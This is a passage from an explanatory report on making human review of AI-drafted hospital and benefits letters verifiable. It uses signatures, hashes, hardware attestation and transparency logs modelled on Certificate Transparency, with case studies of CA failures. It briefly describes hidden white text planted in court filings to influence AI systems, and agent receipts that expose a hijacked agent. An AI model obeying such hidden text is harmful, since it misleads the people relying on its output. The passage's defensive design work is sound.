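2. If the pharmacist changes anything, the software makes a new file, displays it and computes a new hash.
3. When the pharmacist approves the letter, the software puts the latest hash into the attestation and selects the signing key by its fingerprint, a hash of the public key.
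4. The pharmacist touches the security key to sign, and the software immediately verifies the signature against the pharmacist's certificate.
5. Just before the letter leaves, the mail system computes the hash of the outgoing file again and blocks the letter if it differs from the one in the attestation.
6. The doctor's software repeats the comparison when the letter arrives.

The mail system should compute its own hash from the outgoing file. If it copies the hash from the review software, the comparison will always succeed, even when the wrong file is in the outbox.

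A matching hash also doesn't guarantee that the doctor sees what the pharmacist saw, because some files fetch part of their content when opened. For example, a field in a letter could look up the current dose in a database, so the dose on the screen could change while the bytes stayed the same. The finished file should therefore contain everything it displays, with no scripts or outside links, as the archival version of the PDF format requires.

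The opposite problem is content that is in the file but invisible on the page, like the white text that a litigant hid in court filings to influence AI systems. The pharmacist would sign it without seeing it. Software can extract all the text from the finished file, compare it with what is visible, and refuse the file if the two differ.

#### Edits after approval

Any edit should void the attestation, even a spelling correction. This is stricter than the European Commission's approach to AI-written articles, where only a substantive AI edit after approval cancels the exemption from labelling. The stricter rule is needed because the mail system has to determine immediately whether an attestation is still valid, whereas a publisher can argue later about whether an edit was substantive. Even a one-character edit can change the meaning, as when 5 mg becomes 50 mg.

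Staff will complain about the extra work, so an estimate is useful. Suppose someone edits 100 of every 1,000 letters after approval. Reviewing those letters again in full, at five minutes each, takes about 8.3 hours. If the software highlights the changes and the pharmacist needs only a minute for each letter, it takes about 1.7 hours. The shorter check should have a different statement, because the pharmacist has not reread the whole letter. The statement could say, "I reviewed an earlier version and have now checked the changes," and give the hash of that earlier version.

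The hospital could also void fewer attestations by having the pharmacist sign only the list of medicines. The office could then correct the family doctor's address without a new review. This is reasonable if the attestation also covers the patient's identity. Otherwise someone could put a correct, properly signed list in another patient's letter, and the hash would still match.

#### Choosing the right key

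shenetworks advises CAs to select keys by fingerprint and never by label. A label is only a name that someone typed, and two keys can share it, but two different public keys will not have the same fingerprint in practice.

This works only if somebody records the fingerprint at the right moment. If eMudhra had recorded each original key's fingerprint as soon as the HSM created the key, a comparison would have shown that the keys in the certificates were different. By waiting until after the rehearsal, it might have recorded the defective keys' fingerprints instead and found no mismatch. A fingerprint also doesn't show whether a key is weak, so a CA or attester should test separately for known weaknesses. Testing for private keys as small as eMudhra's takes at most 255 steps.

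A pharmacist's signing key needs no copy, so the device can create the key internally and never release it. If the pharmacist loses the device, the hospital can revoke the certificate and issue a new device with a new key, and anyone can still use the old public key to check letters signed before the loss. This gives hospitals an advantage over CAs, which usually need copies of their signing keys because losing one would disrupt everyone who depends on it. eMudhra's failure involved copying and moving keys, and it affected all 16 intermediates.

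The hospital does need a longer-lived key to sign the pharmacists' certificates. That key probably justifies a ceremony, with an outside review of the script and a rehearsal on throwaway keys.

#### When a check fails

Suppose the mail system blocks a letter because the hash does not match. The quickest fix is to ask the pharmacist to sign again. This will nearly always work, because the new signature will match whatever file is now in the outbox. eMudhra did the same with its revocation lists.

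A hospital should treat the mismatch as an incident instead. Staff should keep both files and both hashes, and hold the letter until someone has compared the two versions. Someone who needs the letter sent should not decide what went wrong. If several letters fail together, as six of eMudhra's lists did, the cause is probably in the system and may also have affected letters that passed.

A written explanation is not enough. eMudhra's written theory was that staff had used the wrong key, but the signatures would also have failed if the certificates contained the wrong key. Comparing the keys with a record made at their creation would have distinguished between the two theories. The hospital's investigators should likewise look for a test that their preferred explanation could fail. For example, if they think that a clerk only opened the letter and saved it again, they could check whether the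 text of the two files is identical.

The check won't work if it raises too many false alarms. CrossCert's staff were used to clearing software warnings and cleared important ones too. If the hospital's system adds the date to a letter each time someone prints it, every reprint will cause a mismatch, and people will soon click past the warnings. The hospital should remove harmless causes like this before it starts using the check.

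Outsiders also need a way to report failures. Sectigo's warning email to eMudhra was quarantined for two days while eMudhra's faulty lists stayed online. eMudhra now reviews its quarantined email daily. A family doctor whose software rejects an attestation should be able to reach someone at the hospital who can stop further letters from being signed.

### What hardware can prove

Hardware-rooted attestation is a statement signed with a key that a manufacturer has built into a chip. It can give the hospital, and anyone who later examines its records, evidence about the equipment a pharmacist used, but not about the pharmacist's review.

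Many security keys and HSMs can produce a signed statement that a particular signing key was created inside the device and cannot leave it. The hospital can ask for this statement before it issues a pharmacist's certificate, and refuse any key created elsewhere and imported. This guards against copied keys. It would also have been a useful check for eMudhra, the CA with two objects under one label, because it had imported the defective keys back into the HSM.

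The other type concerns the software. When a computer starts, a security chip can store the hash of each program before that program runs. The hospital's server sends the computer a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the stored hashes. The server then compares the hashes with those of the approved versions. The random number prevents the computer from sending an answer saved before somebody installed malware.

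With both types, the hospital can tell that an approved version of the review software was running and that the signature came from a key inside the pharmacist's device. This makes the trick with the 5 mg and 50 mg letters much harder, because an altered viewer would have a different hash. The two types together would still not expose malware that breaks into the approved viewer after it starts.

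Nikon's case shows the other limit. Horshack used a genuine camera with Nikon's own software, and the fault was in that software, so a check against a list of approved versions would have passed. Including the software version in each attestation is still useful. If the hospital later finds a fault in one version of the viewer, it can identify the letters that pharmacists signed with that version and doesn't have to withdraw every letter.

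As with any signature, none of this shows that the pharmacist read the letter.

### Signing the draft as well

So far, only the pharmacist has signed anything. The AI system that writes the drafts could also sign a record of each one, containing its hash, the model's version and the time. Sokolov's format already has fields for these. The pharmacist's attestation would then contain the hashes of both the signed draft and the final letter.

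Having the AI system sign each draft when it writes it helps an auditor check the strongest wording for the city office's benefits letters, in which the caseworker lists the faults they found. A caseworker who wanted to look diligent could insert an error into the stored draft and claim to have corrected it, but the altered draft would no longer match the signature. In a case like JMOR v Artist Alley, the court could compare the hashes of the filed document and the signed draft. If they were the same, nobody had corrected the filed document, regardless of any claims about another file.

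Signed drafts also expose letters sent without review. If the AI system signed 1,000 drafts and the hospital sent 1,000 letters but has only 940 attestations, 60 letters were sent without one. The attestations alone would not reveal this, because they exist only for the other 940 letters.

The strength of the evidence depends on who holds the drafting system's key. If the hospital holds the key, it can sign an invented draft at any time. An outside timestamp makes this difficult to do after a complaint has arrived. Faking a draft would be harder still if the AI provider held the key and signed each draft as it left the model.

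Hashes can also reveal private information. A hospital might share its records with only hashes in place of patients' medicines, to keep those private. This is fairly safe when a hash covers a whole letter. But if the record contains a separate hash for each dose, an outsider can hash every plausible dose and see which one matches, much as anyone could find eMudhra's private keys by counting. To prevent this, the software should add a long random value to each dose before hashing it, and keep that value with the patient's record for anyone who has the right to check.

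## Publishing attestations in a log that outsiders can inspect

A hospital that keeps its attestations and signed drafts only on its own machines can delete the embarrassing ones before an auditor arrives. CAs could once hide problems too. DigiNotar did not disclose its false certificates for weeks, and the owners of the affected domains had no list to check. Engineers at Google designed Certificate Transparency (CT) to fix this. Under CT, CAs submit their certificates to public, append-only transparency logs, whose operators cannot alter or hide entries without leaving evidence.

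### From submission to the browser

A new certificate goes through these steps, according to transparency.dev's *Certificate Transparency*:

1. The CA checks that the applicant controls the domain. It then creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the final certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs.
3. Each log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). This is the operator's signed promise to add the entry within a fixed period, usually 24 hours.
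4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website's owner.
5. Each log adds the precertificate to its records and signs a new summary of everything it holds.
6. When someone visits the website, the browser checks the SCTs.
7. Monitors, which anyone can run, download the new entries and look for suspicious ones. A domain owner can ask a monitor to send an alert whenever a certificate for their domain appears.

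Certificate authorities submit a precertificate first because the final certificate has to contain the signed certificate timestamps (SCTs), and a log issues an SCT only after it receives the certificate's contents.

Browser makers made logging hard to avoid. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones, and at least two organisations must run those logs. Chrome rejects a certificate that doesn't meet these requirements. Desktop Firefox has also required SCTs since February 2025 (Keeler, 2025, *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*). Since June 2026, Google has required CAs to log every precertificate before they issue the certificate.

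The hospital's scheme needs a similar rule. If the family doctor's software accepts attestations that are missing from the log, the hospital can log its careful reviews and leave out the rest.

### Proving that an entry is in the log

A log stores its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that reduces any number of entries to one hash. Suppose the log holds eight attestations. The log's software hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats this to get two, and then one, called the root hash. Changing any attestation would change the root hash. The operator signs and publishes each new root hash.

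An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the tree. For the third attestation, the operator supplies three hashes, which cover the fourth attestation, the first two together, and the last four together. The doctor's software hashes the third attestation, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root hash.

Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with 2³⁰ entries (about 1.07 billion) needs 30 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 960 bytes. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for Sectigo 'Tiger2026h2'* lists about 1.54 billion entries for one log, which takes 31 hashes. A hospital that logged 1,000 letters a day would take almost 3,000 years to reach 2³⁰ entries.

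A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose the doctor's software saved the root hash when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. The old root hash should be one of the two hashes directly below the new one. The operator supplies the other hash, which covers entries five to eight, and the software checks that the two together produce the new root hash. If the operator had changed or removed one of the first four entries, the check would fail. Logs whose sizes are not powers of two need a few more hashes, but the check works the same way.

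### Promises and double records

An SCT is weaker than an inclusion proof. Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency* (2023) points out that browsers check only that the log operator promised to add the certificate. CT's designers accepted this because logs add entries in batches, while website owners expect a certificate within seconds. If a dishonest CA conspired with two dishonest log operators, browsers would accept a certificate that never appeared in public. Chrome later checks a small sample of the SCTs it encounters against Google's records, which could expose the deception.

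Log operators can also break their promises by accident. In *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures*, Ayer counts 23 log failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of which ended the log. In six cases, the log had issued an SCT for an entry it never added. Ayer recommends that a log return an SCT only after it has signed and stored a root hash that covers the entry.

Most letters can wait a few minutes, so a hospital can hold each one until its attestation is in the log, then send the inclusion proof with the letter. The doctor's software can check the proof without contacting the log, so the log's operator doesn't learn which doctor is reading which letter.

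A dishonest operator could also keep two trees and show them to different people. For example, it could show the regulator a tree that omits the attestations of a pharmacist who signs 400 letters a day. Every proof would be valid within its own tree, and the regulator would discover the deception only by comparing root hashes with someone who had seen the other tree. In CT, nobody routinely makes this comparison on behalf of browsers. *CTng* (Kong, James and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have proposed "gossip" protocols for exchanging root hashes, but nobody has standardised or deployed them. Four of the failures in Ayer's count involved conflicting root hashes. In one, an operator had reused a log's key for a test log.

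Kong and colleagues propose that monitors compare what each log has shown them and jointly sign the result. The signature is valid only if enough monitors take part. The prototype supports 32 monitors, up to 8 of which can be faulty or corrupt. A simpler version might be enough for hospitals. The pharmacists' regulator and a few other hospitals could each check that a new root hash is consistent with the last one they saw, then sign it, and the doctor's software could require several of these signatures.

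Educated Guesswork doubts that CT needs Merkle trees, since browsers do not check the proofs. In practice, it argues, the logs mostly countersign and publish certificates, which a much simpler system could do. CT has still exposed serious failures, because most CA problems are mistakes that nobody is trying to hide. But a hospital facing a complaint does have something to hide, so proofs are worth having in a log of reviews, provided that somebody checks them.

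### How one wrong bit ended a log

At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, a monitor called Cert Spotter raised an alert about a log called Yeti 2022. Andrew Ayer, the researcher who had found CrossCert's suspicious certificates in 2017, ran the monitor. It had downloaded the log's first 65,569,149 entries and calculated their root hash, which did not match the one the log's operator had signed.

Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, tried changing each bit of its hash in turn, and found one change that produced a match. According to agwa.name's *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (2021), a hardware error or a cosmic ray had probably flipped that bit before the operator signed the root hash. The operator could not repair the log because it had already published the root hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct an entry that matches a given wrong hash. The log stopped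 taking entries, and browsers were due to stop relying on it.

No website was affected, because each certificate also had an SCT from another log. The hospital should likewise get inclusion proofs from two logs with different operators, because with only one log, a single wrong bit could invalidate the attestations on thousands of sound letters. The operator should not be able to fix even an obvious error by hand, since the same access would allow changing a reviewer's name.

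### The test certificates for google.com

On 14 September 2015, a CA owned by Symantec created an extended validation (EV) precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required logging for EV certificates since January, so the precertificate went into public logs, where Google found it. *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) announced the discovery by 18 September. The precertificate came from internal testing at Symantec and was valid for only one day. Google had no reason to think its users had been at risk.

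The logs also helped Google check Symantec's explanation. After investigating, Symantec reported that it had issued 23 test certificates, covering five organisations, without the domain owners' knowledge. Google then found several more with "only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work" (Sleevi, 2015, *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*). After a second audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

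Symantec had full access to its own records and still missed certificates that an outsider found in minutes. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log all its new certificates from June 2016, not only the extended validation (EV) ones. Those logs later exposed the CrossCert certificates that led browsers to distrust Symantec.

### The certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that millions of devices use to look up websites. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian CA Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. All twelve went into public logs. The first public complaint Cloudflare knows of was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, more than 18 months after the first certificate.

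Cloudflare was unusually well placed to notice the unauthorized certificates, because it operates logs and runs a monitor that warns customers about certificates for their domains. Yet in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits that "We failed three times". Its monitor did not send alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Even for ordinary domains, it had not filtered the alerts well enough, and there were too many certificates to check by hand. It had also not switched on alerts for all its domains, because they were so noisy.

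The first warnings also failed, because Cloudflare staff misjudged them. One report came through the company's official channel on 2 September and another arrived early the next day. The company began to act after a message on a public mailing list later that day, and Fina had revoked all the certificates by the following morning.

Fina said that it had issued the certificates for internal testing and that someone had entered the addresses incorrectly. It had revoked five of the twelve within 33 minutes of issuing them but then issued more. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox and Apple's software did not. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky because most software that uses the 1.1.1.1 service does not require certificates to be logged, so these could have worked there without appearing in a log.

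In both cases the certificates were in the log. Google made its discovery public within four days, while Cloudflare, which had comparable expertise and its own monitor, went a year and a half without checking.

### Who would watch a log of reviews

A domain owner who wants to spot a false certificate quickly has to download every certificate log continuously, according to *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs* (2017). One log with 1.54 billion entries was growing by about 428,000 an hour. Most people who monitor the logs therefore pay or trust someone else to do it.

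These services also make mistakes. *Certificate Transparency Revisited* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier tests in which popular monitors missed between 12.6% and 52.3% of the relevant certificates. It also reports a 52-day trial that compared results from six monitors and found 14 apparent faults. One monitor treated uppercase and lowercase letters as different, so an attacker could have hidden a false certificate for www.facebook.com by writing the name as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

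According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome security engineers take turns watching the logs and aim to respond to problems within 24 hours. But monitoring still depends heavily on a few enthusiasts. In July 2025 Cloudflare withdrew some new logs from Chrome's approval process because one had missing data. In *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*, Valenta (2025) credited the Chrome team with finding the problem, but a member of that team replied that the credit belonged to Andrew Ayer. Ayer had already found the CrossCert certificates and the Yeti 2022 fault.

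A log of reviews would have fewer people able to spot problems than a certificate log. A domain owner can recognise a false certificate, but a patient or family doctor who looks up an attestation learns only that it exists. Suspicious patterns appear across hundreds of entries, and somebody has to be paid to look for them. This could be the pharmacists' regulator or the hospital's liability insurer, which has money at stake if wrong doses get through. The scheme's operators should name a watcher with a budget before they open the log.

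Whoever monitors the log should also be tested. With the regulator's agreement, an auditor could log attestations from an invented pharmacist who signs 400 letters a day, and measure how long it takes for anyone to complain. The auditor would first have to deposit a sealed description of the test, so that nobody could later pass off a real scandal as a test.

Pharmacists can watch for misuse of their own names, but an alert for every signature would soon be as noisy as Cloudflare's. A weekly summary, such as "Your key signed 412 letters at two hospitals," would be better. A pharmacist who works at only one hospital would notice the second one immediately.

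### What the log could reveal

The simplest warning sign is speed. A pharmacist who signs 400 letters in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. Jeffrey Stephan had the same amount of time for each of his mortgage papers. If a proper check takes five minutes, 400 checks would take more than 33 hours. Anyone with access to the log could do this calculation after the first day.

The log could also show that a pharmacist never rejects anything, but only if it records rejections as well as approvals. Suppose that 5% of the drafts contain a wrong dose and that a careful pharmacist catches 80% of those. That pharmacist should reject about 16 of 400 letters, and the chance of rejecting none is 0.96⁴⁰⁰, or about one in 12 million. If the AI system got only one letter in a thousand wrong, the same pharmacist would have a 73% chance of rejecting none, so a day without rejections would be little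 evidence of careless review.

Neither pattern proves that a review was false. The hospital might have sent 400 two-line letters that day, or a pharmacist might have read 20 letters over the morning and signed them all just before lunch, which would look like 20 reviews in a minute. The watcher should treat an odd pattern as a reason to ask questions. The review software could make the answers easier to check by logging when the pharmacist opened each letter as well as when they signed it.

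Comparing reviewers also helps. If four pharmacists at a hospital take about five minutes per letter and a fifth takes 40 seconds, the fifth may be careless, have easier letters or be unusually good. If all five take 40 seconds, the daily quota is the more likely cause, and the watcher should question the managers first.

### What it could not reveal

The log records when someone signed, but not whether they were paying attention. A pharmacist who opens a letter, ignores it for five minutes and signs would produce the same entries as one who checked every dose.

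Timings become less informative once people know their speed is being measured. A program can wait a random time, averaging five minutes, before it sends each signing request. If the security key needs a touch, the pharmacist can fake the timings almost as well by hand, by opening twelve letters at once, taking an hour's lunch and signing them all afterwards. Each letter would have been open for an hour, and the hour divided by twelve letters would give an average of five minutes each. The software can count only the time when a letter is in front of the other windows, but that would not show whether the pharmacist was looking at the screen.

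Managers could hide an impossible workload by spreading it over several people's keys. If one person signs 400 letters with the keys of five pharmacists, the log shows 80 signatures per key, or one every six minutes. The weekly messages might expose this, unless the other four pharmacists had agreed to it. A pharmacist could also easily fake rejections by occasionally sending back a good draft and approving the next version.

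A reviewer who fakes pauses by waiting five minutes before each signature cannot sign 400 letters a day, so an employer that wants volume gains little from the practice. It suits a reviewer who wants to do something else with the time. The most trustworthy timings are probably those recorded before anyone knew that outsiders would study them, so a watcher should analyse a hospital's old records before announcing any threshold.

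Publishing the timings could do harm, too. A hospital's managers can read the log, and they may use it to find the slowest pharmacist, as Cigna's managers used monthly scorecards. Honest reviewers would then face pressure from their employer to hurry and from the watcher to take longer. The scheme could forbid employers to use the log to set targets, just as the rules on cervical smears forbid using the daily limit as a target.

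### Keeping patients and reviewers private

Certificate logs make public some information that some of their users would rather keep private. *The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem* (2018) reports that outsiders began looking up the researchers' new domain names within minutes to hours of the names appearing in the logs. Some of these lookups coincided with scans for ways into the servers, which suggests that attackers were using the logs to find targets.

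Some companies kept certificates out of the logs to hide the names of unannounced products or internal servers. DigiCert removed that option in June 2026 because of Google's new rule (DigiCert, 2026). Customers who need secrecy must now use private certificates, which browsers do not trust by default.

A hospital cannot publish its letters, so the log should contain only their hashes, each made with a random value. But the time, the hospital and the reviewer's name can still reveal sensitive information. A neighbour might work out who was admitted from an attestation that a small clinic logged at three in the morning. A caseworker who refuses someone's housing benefit may not want their name in a public log.

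The log could identify each reviewer by a fixed number that only the regulator can match to a name. The watcher could still see that reviewer 5821 signs 400 letters a day. Colleagues who know who worked on Sunday night could match some of the numbers to names, so the public version might also round times to the nearest hour. Rounding would hide a burst of 20 signatures in a minute but leave daily totals visible.

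Another option is to let only regulators, auditors and approved researchers read the entries, while anyone can see the signed root hashes. Nobody can read the entries from a root hash, but publishing the hashes would stop the hospital from rewriting entries before an inspection. However, a stranger like Ayer could no longer find a problem that everyone else had missed, which is how several of the worst certificate failures came to light. Restricted access is probably still the right choice for medical letters, and the operator could publish monthly totals for each reviewer number so that strangers have something to check.

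Complaints about a log can also reveal secrets. Suppose a family doctor has a signed promise that an attestation would enter the log, but the attestation never appeared. Sending the promise to the regulator would show which letter it concerned. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) presents a way for browsers to report such a failure without revealing the website. The method requires the log to keep its entries in time order. The browser proves that it holds a valid promise whose timestamp falls between those of two neighbouring entries, so the promised entry must be missing. The proof reveals none of the three timestamps.

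The proof is about 330 kilobytes and takes about five seconds to make and three to check, which is acceptable because such proofs are rarely needed. But the recipient learns only that some entry is missing, which Eskandarian and colleagues acknowledge makes the log harder to investigate. A regulator that may lawfully see patient records would be better off receiving the promise itself.

### Sigstore and SCITT

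An attester could use existing log software. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, runs a public transparency log called Rekor, in which programmers record signatures on the programs they release. A log entry for a review would look much the same, with the hash of a letter instead of a program.

The IETF is working on a more general standard called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust). Under SCITT, someone signs a statement about a product and registers it with a transparency service, which returns a receipt proving that the statement is in its log. The product could be a shipment, a program or, in principle, a letter drafted by AI. The work so far focuses on supply chains, so an attester would have to define fields for the reviewer and the scope of the check.

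Finding every relevant entry is harder than proving that one entry exists. A watcher who asks for all of reviewer 5821's attestations might receive only ten of twenty, each with a valid inclusion proof, and nothing would show that the rest were missing. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) reports that Rekor's search function does not cover every field that an outside scheme might use. The watcher can instead download the whole log, which is practical for a hospital's log.

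### Receipts from the systems a reviewer uses

So far, every entry in the log comes from the reviewer or the hospital's review software, so the party under suspicion writes the evidence. Figuera has the same objection to the activity records of AI agents, which usually come from the agent itself or the company that runs it. The proposed protocol, called Sello, gets the record from whichever service the agent contacts:

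1. The agent calls a service, such as a payment system, and presents a token from its owner.
2. The service does what the agent asked, or refuses.
3. It writes a receipt with the time, the type of action, the result, and hashes of what it received and returned.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a transparency log.
5. The owner later finds the receipts in the log, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

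A hijacked agent cannot forge these receipts because it does not have the service's key. In Figuera's tests on a laptop, creating a receipt took about 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took about 0.28, not counting the time to reach a real log over the network.

The same idea could support a claim of review. The pharmacist attests that they compared the doses with the prescribing record. If the prescribing system signs a receipt whenever someone opens a patient's record, the watcher can look for a receipt from the minutes before the pharmacist signed. In the city office, the document store could sign a receipt whenever a caseworker opens a payslip, so a caseworker who copied an AI system's answer without opening the payslip would have no receipt.

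Figuera concedes that an agent's missing receipt is hard to interpret, because the agent may have done nothing or may have acted through a service that issues no receipts. A missing receipt is more informative for a review, because the attestation states that the reviewer consulted a particular source. The explanation may still be innocent, such as a printed copy or a fault in the log, so the watcher should ask before accusing anyone.

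A receipt shows only that somebody, or some program, opened the record under the pharmacist's account. The pharmacist could open it without reading it, or an AI agent could open it for them. If the hospital controls the prescribing system and its key, it could also forge receipts for reviews that never happened. Figuera's protocol has the same weakness when a service conspires with the agent's operator. Receipts would be better evidence if an outside company ran the system and the hospital had no access to the key.

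No service had adopted Sello when Figuera described it in May 2026, and Figuera admits that services have little reason to. But hospitals buy their prescribing systems, so they can make signed receipts a condition of the next contract.

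## Auditing attesters and testing reviewers with planted errors

Someone outside the hospital still has to examine its logs, receipts and procedures. Root programmes have long required CAs to hire auditors for similar checks, but the audits have missed serious faults. In 2016 Mozilla stopped accepting reports from one auditor.

### What a CA audit covers

Most CA audits use either WebTrust criteria from CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, or standards from ETSI, a European standards organisation. Under both schemes, the auditor checks what the CA does against its published practice statement and the Baseline Requirements. WebTrust's criteria for website certificates also cover network security, including a rule that CAs install recommended security updates within six months.

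The CA chooses and pays its auditor. Serrano, Hadan and Camp, in *A complete study of P.K.I. (PKI’s Known Incidents)*, call this a direct conflict of interest, because an auditor who reports severe misconduct may get the CA removed from browsers and so lose a client. They do not claim that this conflict often affects what auditors report.

The auditor also can't check every certificate, so they test a sample. Suppose a CA issues 100,000 certificates in a year, 64 of them false, and the auditor draws 100 at random. The sample has about a 6% chance of including a false certificate, which the auditor would still have to recognise. Auditors have also missed faults that affect most certificates, which should be much easier to catch.

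### WoSign

In June 2015 Stephen Schrauger asked the Chinese CA WoSign for a free certificate for med.ucf.edu, part of a university's website, and by mistake also applied for www.ucf.edu. WoSign approved both. He then used a personal page on GitHub to get a certificate for github.com itself. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, WoSign's software let anyone who had passed the check for one domain add any other domain to the order.

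WoSign noticed the GitHub certificates the next day, because the name was on its list of high-value domains, and revoked them. But an employee treated the case as a one-off and did not report a bug. WoSign fixed the bug two months later in an unrelated update. It had still not revoked the university's certificate almost a year after issuing it. On 17 August 2016, GitHub's security team told Google about the certificate for GitHub's domain, and Google began a public investigation with Mozilla and outside researchers (Google, 2016).

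The investigators also found that WoSign had backdated certificates. SHA-1 is a hash function that had become too weak to rely on. From 1 January 2016, the Baseline Requirements forbade CAs to issue certificates that used it, and browsers blocked any dated later. WoSign kept issuing them in January 2016 but dated them December 2015.

Three certificates dated December 2015 contained transparency log timestamps from January 2016. A CA collects those timestamps before signing, so WoSign must have signed all three in January and backdated them. One was dated 20 December and had a timestamp from 18 January. The evidence that WoSign backdated the rest was circumstantial but persuasive. The company almost never issued this type of certificate outside Chinese working days, yet 62 of them were dated 20 December 2015, a Sunday.

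A tester had already found the practice by accident through another CA, StartCom. The tester changed one value in a request to StartCom's automatic service and received a certificate from WoSign, which the tester told Mozilla used SHA-1 and was backdated to 20 December.

WoSign at first denied the backdating but later admitted to 64 certificates, according to the PKI Consortium (2016). It blamed a software fault for six of them and called 47 "normal SHA-1 orders". Google concluded that WoSign had deliberately issued certificates in ways that got around browser restrictions.

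In *WoSign's Ownership of StartCom*, Markham (2016) traced StartCom's ownership to WoSign through a company set up in Hong Kong in August 2015. A Hebrew-speaking lawyer confirmed for Mozilla that, according to the Israeli company authorities, WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015. Mozilla's rules required WoSign to disclose the purchase, but WoSign denied that the requirement applied and tried to suppress the information when others raised it. In September 2016, WoSign announced an "equity investment" in StartCom and described the two companies as independently managed, although WoSign's chief executive was StartCom's only director.

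#### What the auditor missed

WoSign's auditor, the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, did report some faults, including 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers and 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that would stay valid for too long. WoSign itself had told the auditor about the SHA-1 certificates. In its final incident report, WoSign (2016) argued that some of the faults had not broken the rules. Mozilla agreed about the 1,132 SHA-1 certificates, because the rule on how long they could stay valid was only a recommendation.

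The audits missed several faults that outsiders found:

- In April 2015 Google discovered that most or all of WoSign's customer certificates had wrong or missing policy identifiers, and that some contained an advertisement. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these problems. WoSign fixed them partly by rewriting its practice statement to match what it was doing.
- For more than three months in 2015, applicants could choose the port, a numbered entry point on a server, through which WoSign checked their control of a domain. Ordinary users of a shared server can open high-numbered ports, so a researcher obtained a certificate for a university that way.
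- WoSign's next audit did not mention the bug that Schrauger had found.
- In 2016 an outsider noticed that one of WoSign's programs was nearly five years old. The version number was visible in a screenshot that WoSign had published in its own incident report.

WoSign said that the port and domain faults were "too technical" for most auditors to find. Mozilla replied that a CA must disclose its faults to its auditor, and that WoSign knew this because it had disclosed others. Both points undermine the audits, because if auditors mostly repeat what the CA tells them, their reports are least reliable when the CA has something to hide.

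Mozilla announced on a public mailing list that Firefox would stop accepting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom and would block the backdated ones. WoSign could not apply with new roots before June 2017. Mozilla would also no longer accept audits by Ernst & Young Hong Kong. Thayer's *Ernst & Young Hong Kong* later recorded the office as disqualified. The ban did not cover the firm's other offices.

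A hospital's auditor could ask the managers to sign a list of every fault they know about. If a fault surfaces later, investigators can check whether it appears in the list or in the managers' emails. The auditor should also ask who owns any outside firm that supplies reviewers, since a firm the regulator has excluded could return under another name.

### The causes of 379 incidents

WoSign was an extreme case. To find ordinary ones, Serrano and colleagues read more than 1,300 entries, mostly from Mozilla's public bug tracker, and selected 379 incidents up to early 2019. A single incident could involve one certificate or thousands.

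| Cause | Incidents | Reported by the CA itself |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | 91 | 24 |
| CA did not know or misread the rule | 69 | 8 |
| Business decision or testing | 52 | 5 |
| One person's mistake | 37 | 9 |
| Faulty procedure | 29 | 6 |
| Poor check of the applicant | 24 | 4 |
| Poor security | 15 | 2 |
| Other or unknown | 62 | 9 |

In the 52 incidents attributed to business decisions, which include WoSign's backdating, the CA knowingly broke the rules. CAs reported only about a tenth of these incidents themselves, compared with about a quarter of those caused by software bugs. An attester that knowingly lets its reviewers skip the reading is also unlikely to report itself.

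CAs reported 67 of the 379 incidents themselves (18%). Others reported the remaining 312, but Serrano and colleagues did not separate reports by researchers, browser makers, customers and auditors, so their data don't show how many faults auditors found.

In 25 incidents, the audit report itself was wrong, misleading, late or missing. In two others, the recorded cause was that the sample given to the auditor did not include the faulty certificates. An attester's auditor should draw the sample from the transparency log, using random numbers chosen after the audit period has ended, so that the hospital cannot select the letters or prepare them.

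Public records have their own bias, because they contain only what somebody noticed and reported. A CA that discloses its mistakes can look worse than one that hides them. *PKI incident reporting trends* (Abbott, Blasio and colleagues, 2025) extended the collection to 597 reports up to December 2021, but a larger collection doesn't remove this bias.

### Why outsiders and software found more

A certificate contains much of the evidence needed to show that it was mis-issued. A linter is a program that checks each field of a certificate against the rules, such as the limit on how long a certificate can be valid. Once the transparency logs existed, anyone could run a linter on millions of certificates. *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (Kumar et al., 2018) used this method and found that mis-issuance had declined, although some small CAs still made errors at a high rate.

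A linter can check every certificate on the day it appears, while an auditor reads a sample months later. The people who run linters also don't depend on the CA for fees. CAs started using the same tools, and Serrano and colleagues suspect that some CAs corrected and disclosed faults because they expected a researcher to find them. The share of incidents that CAs reported themselves rose from 8% in 2017 to 31% in 2018.

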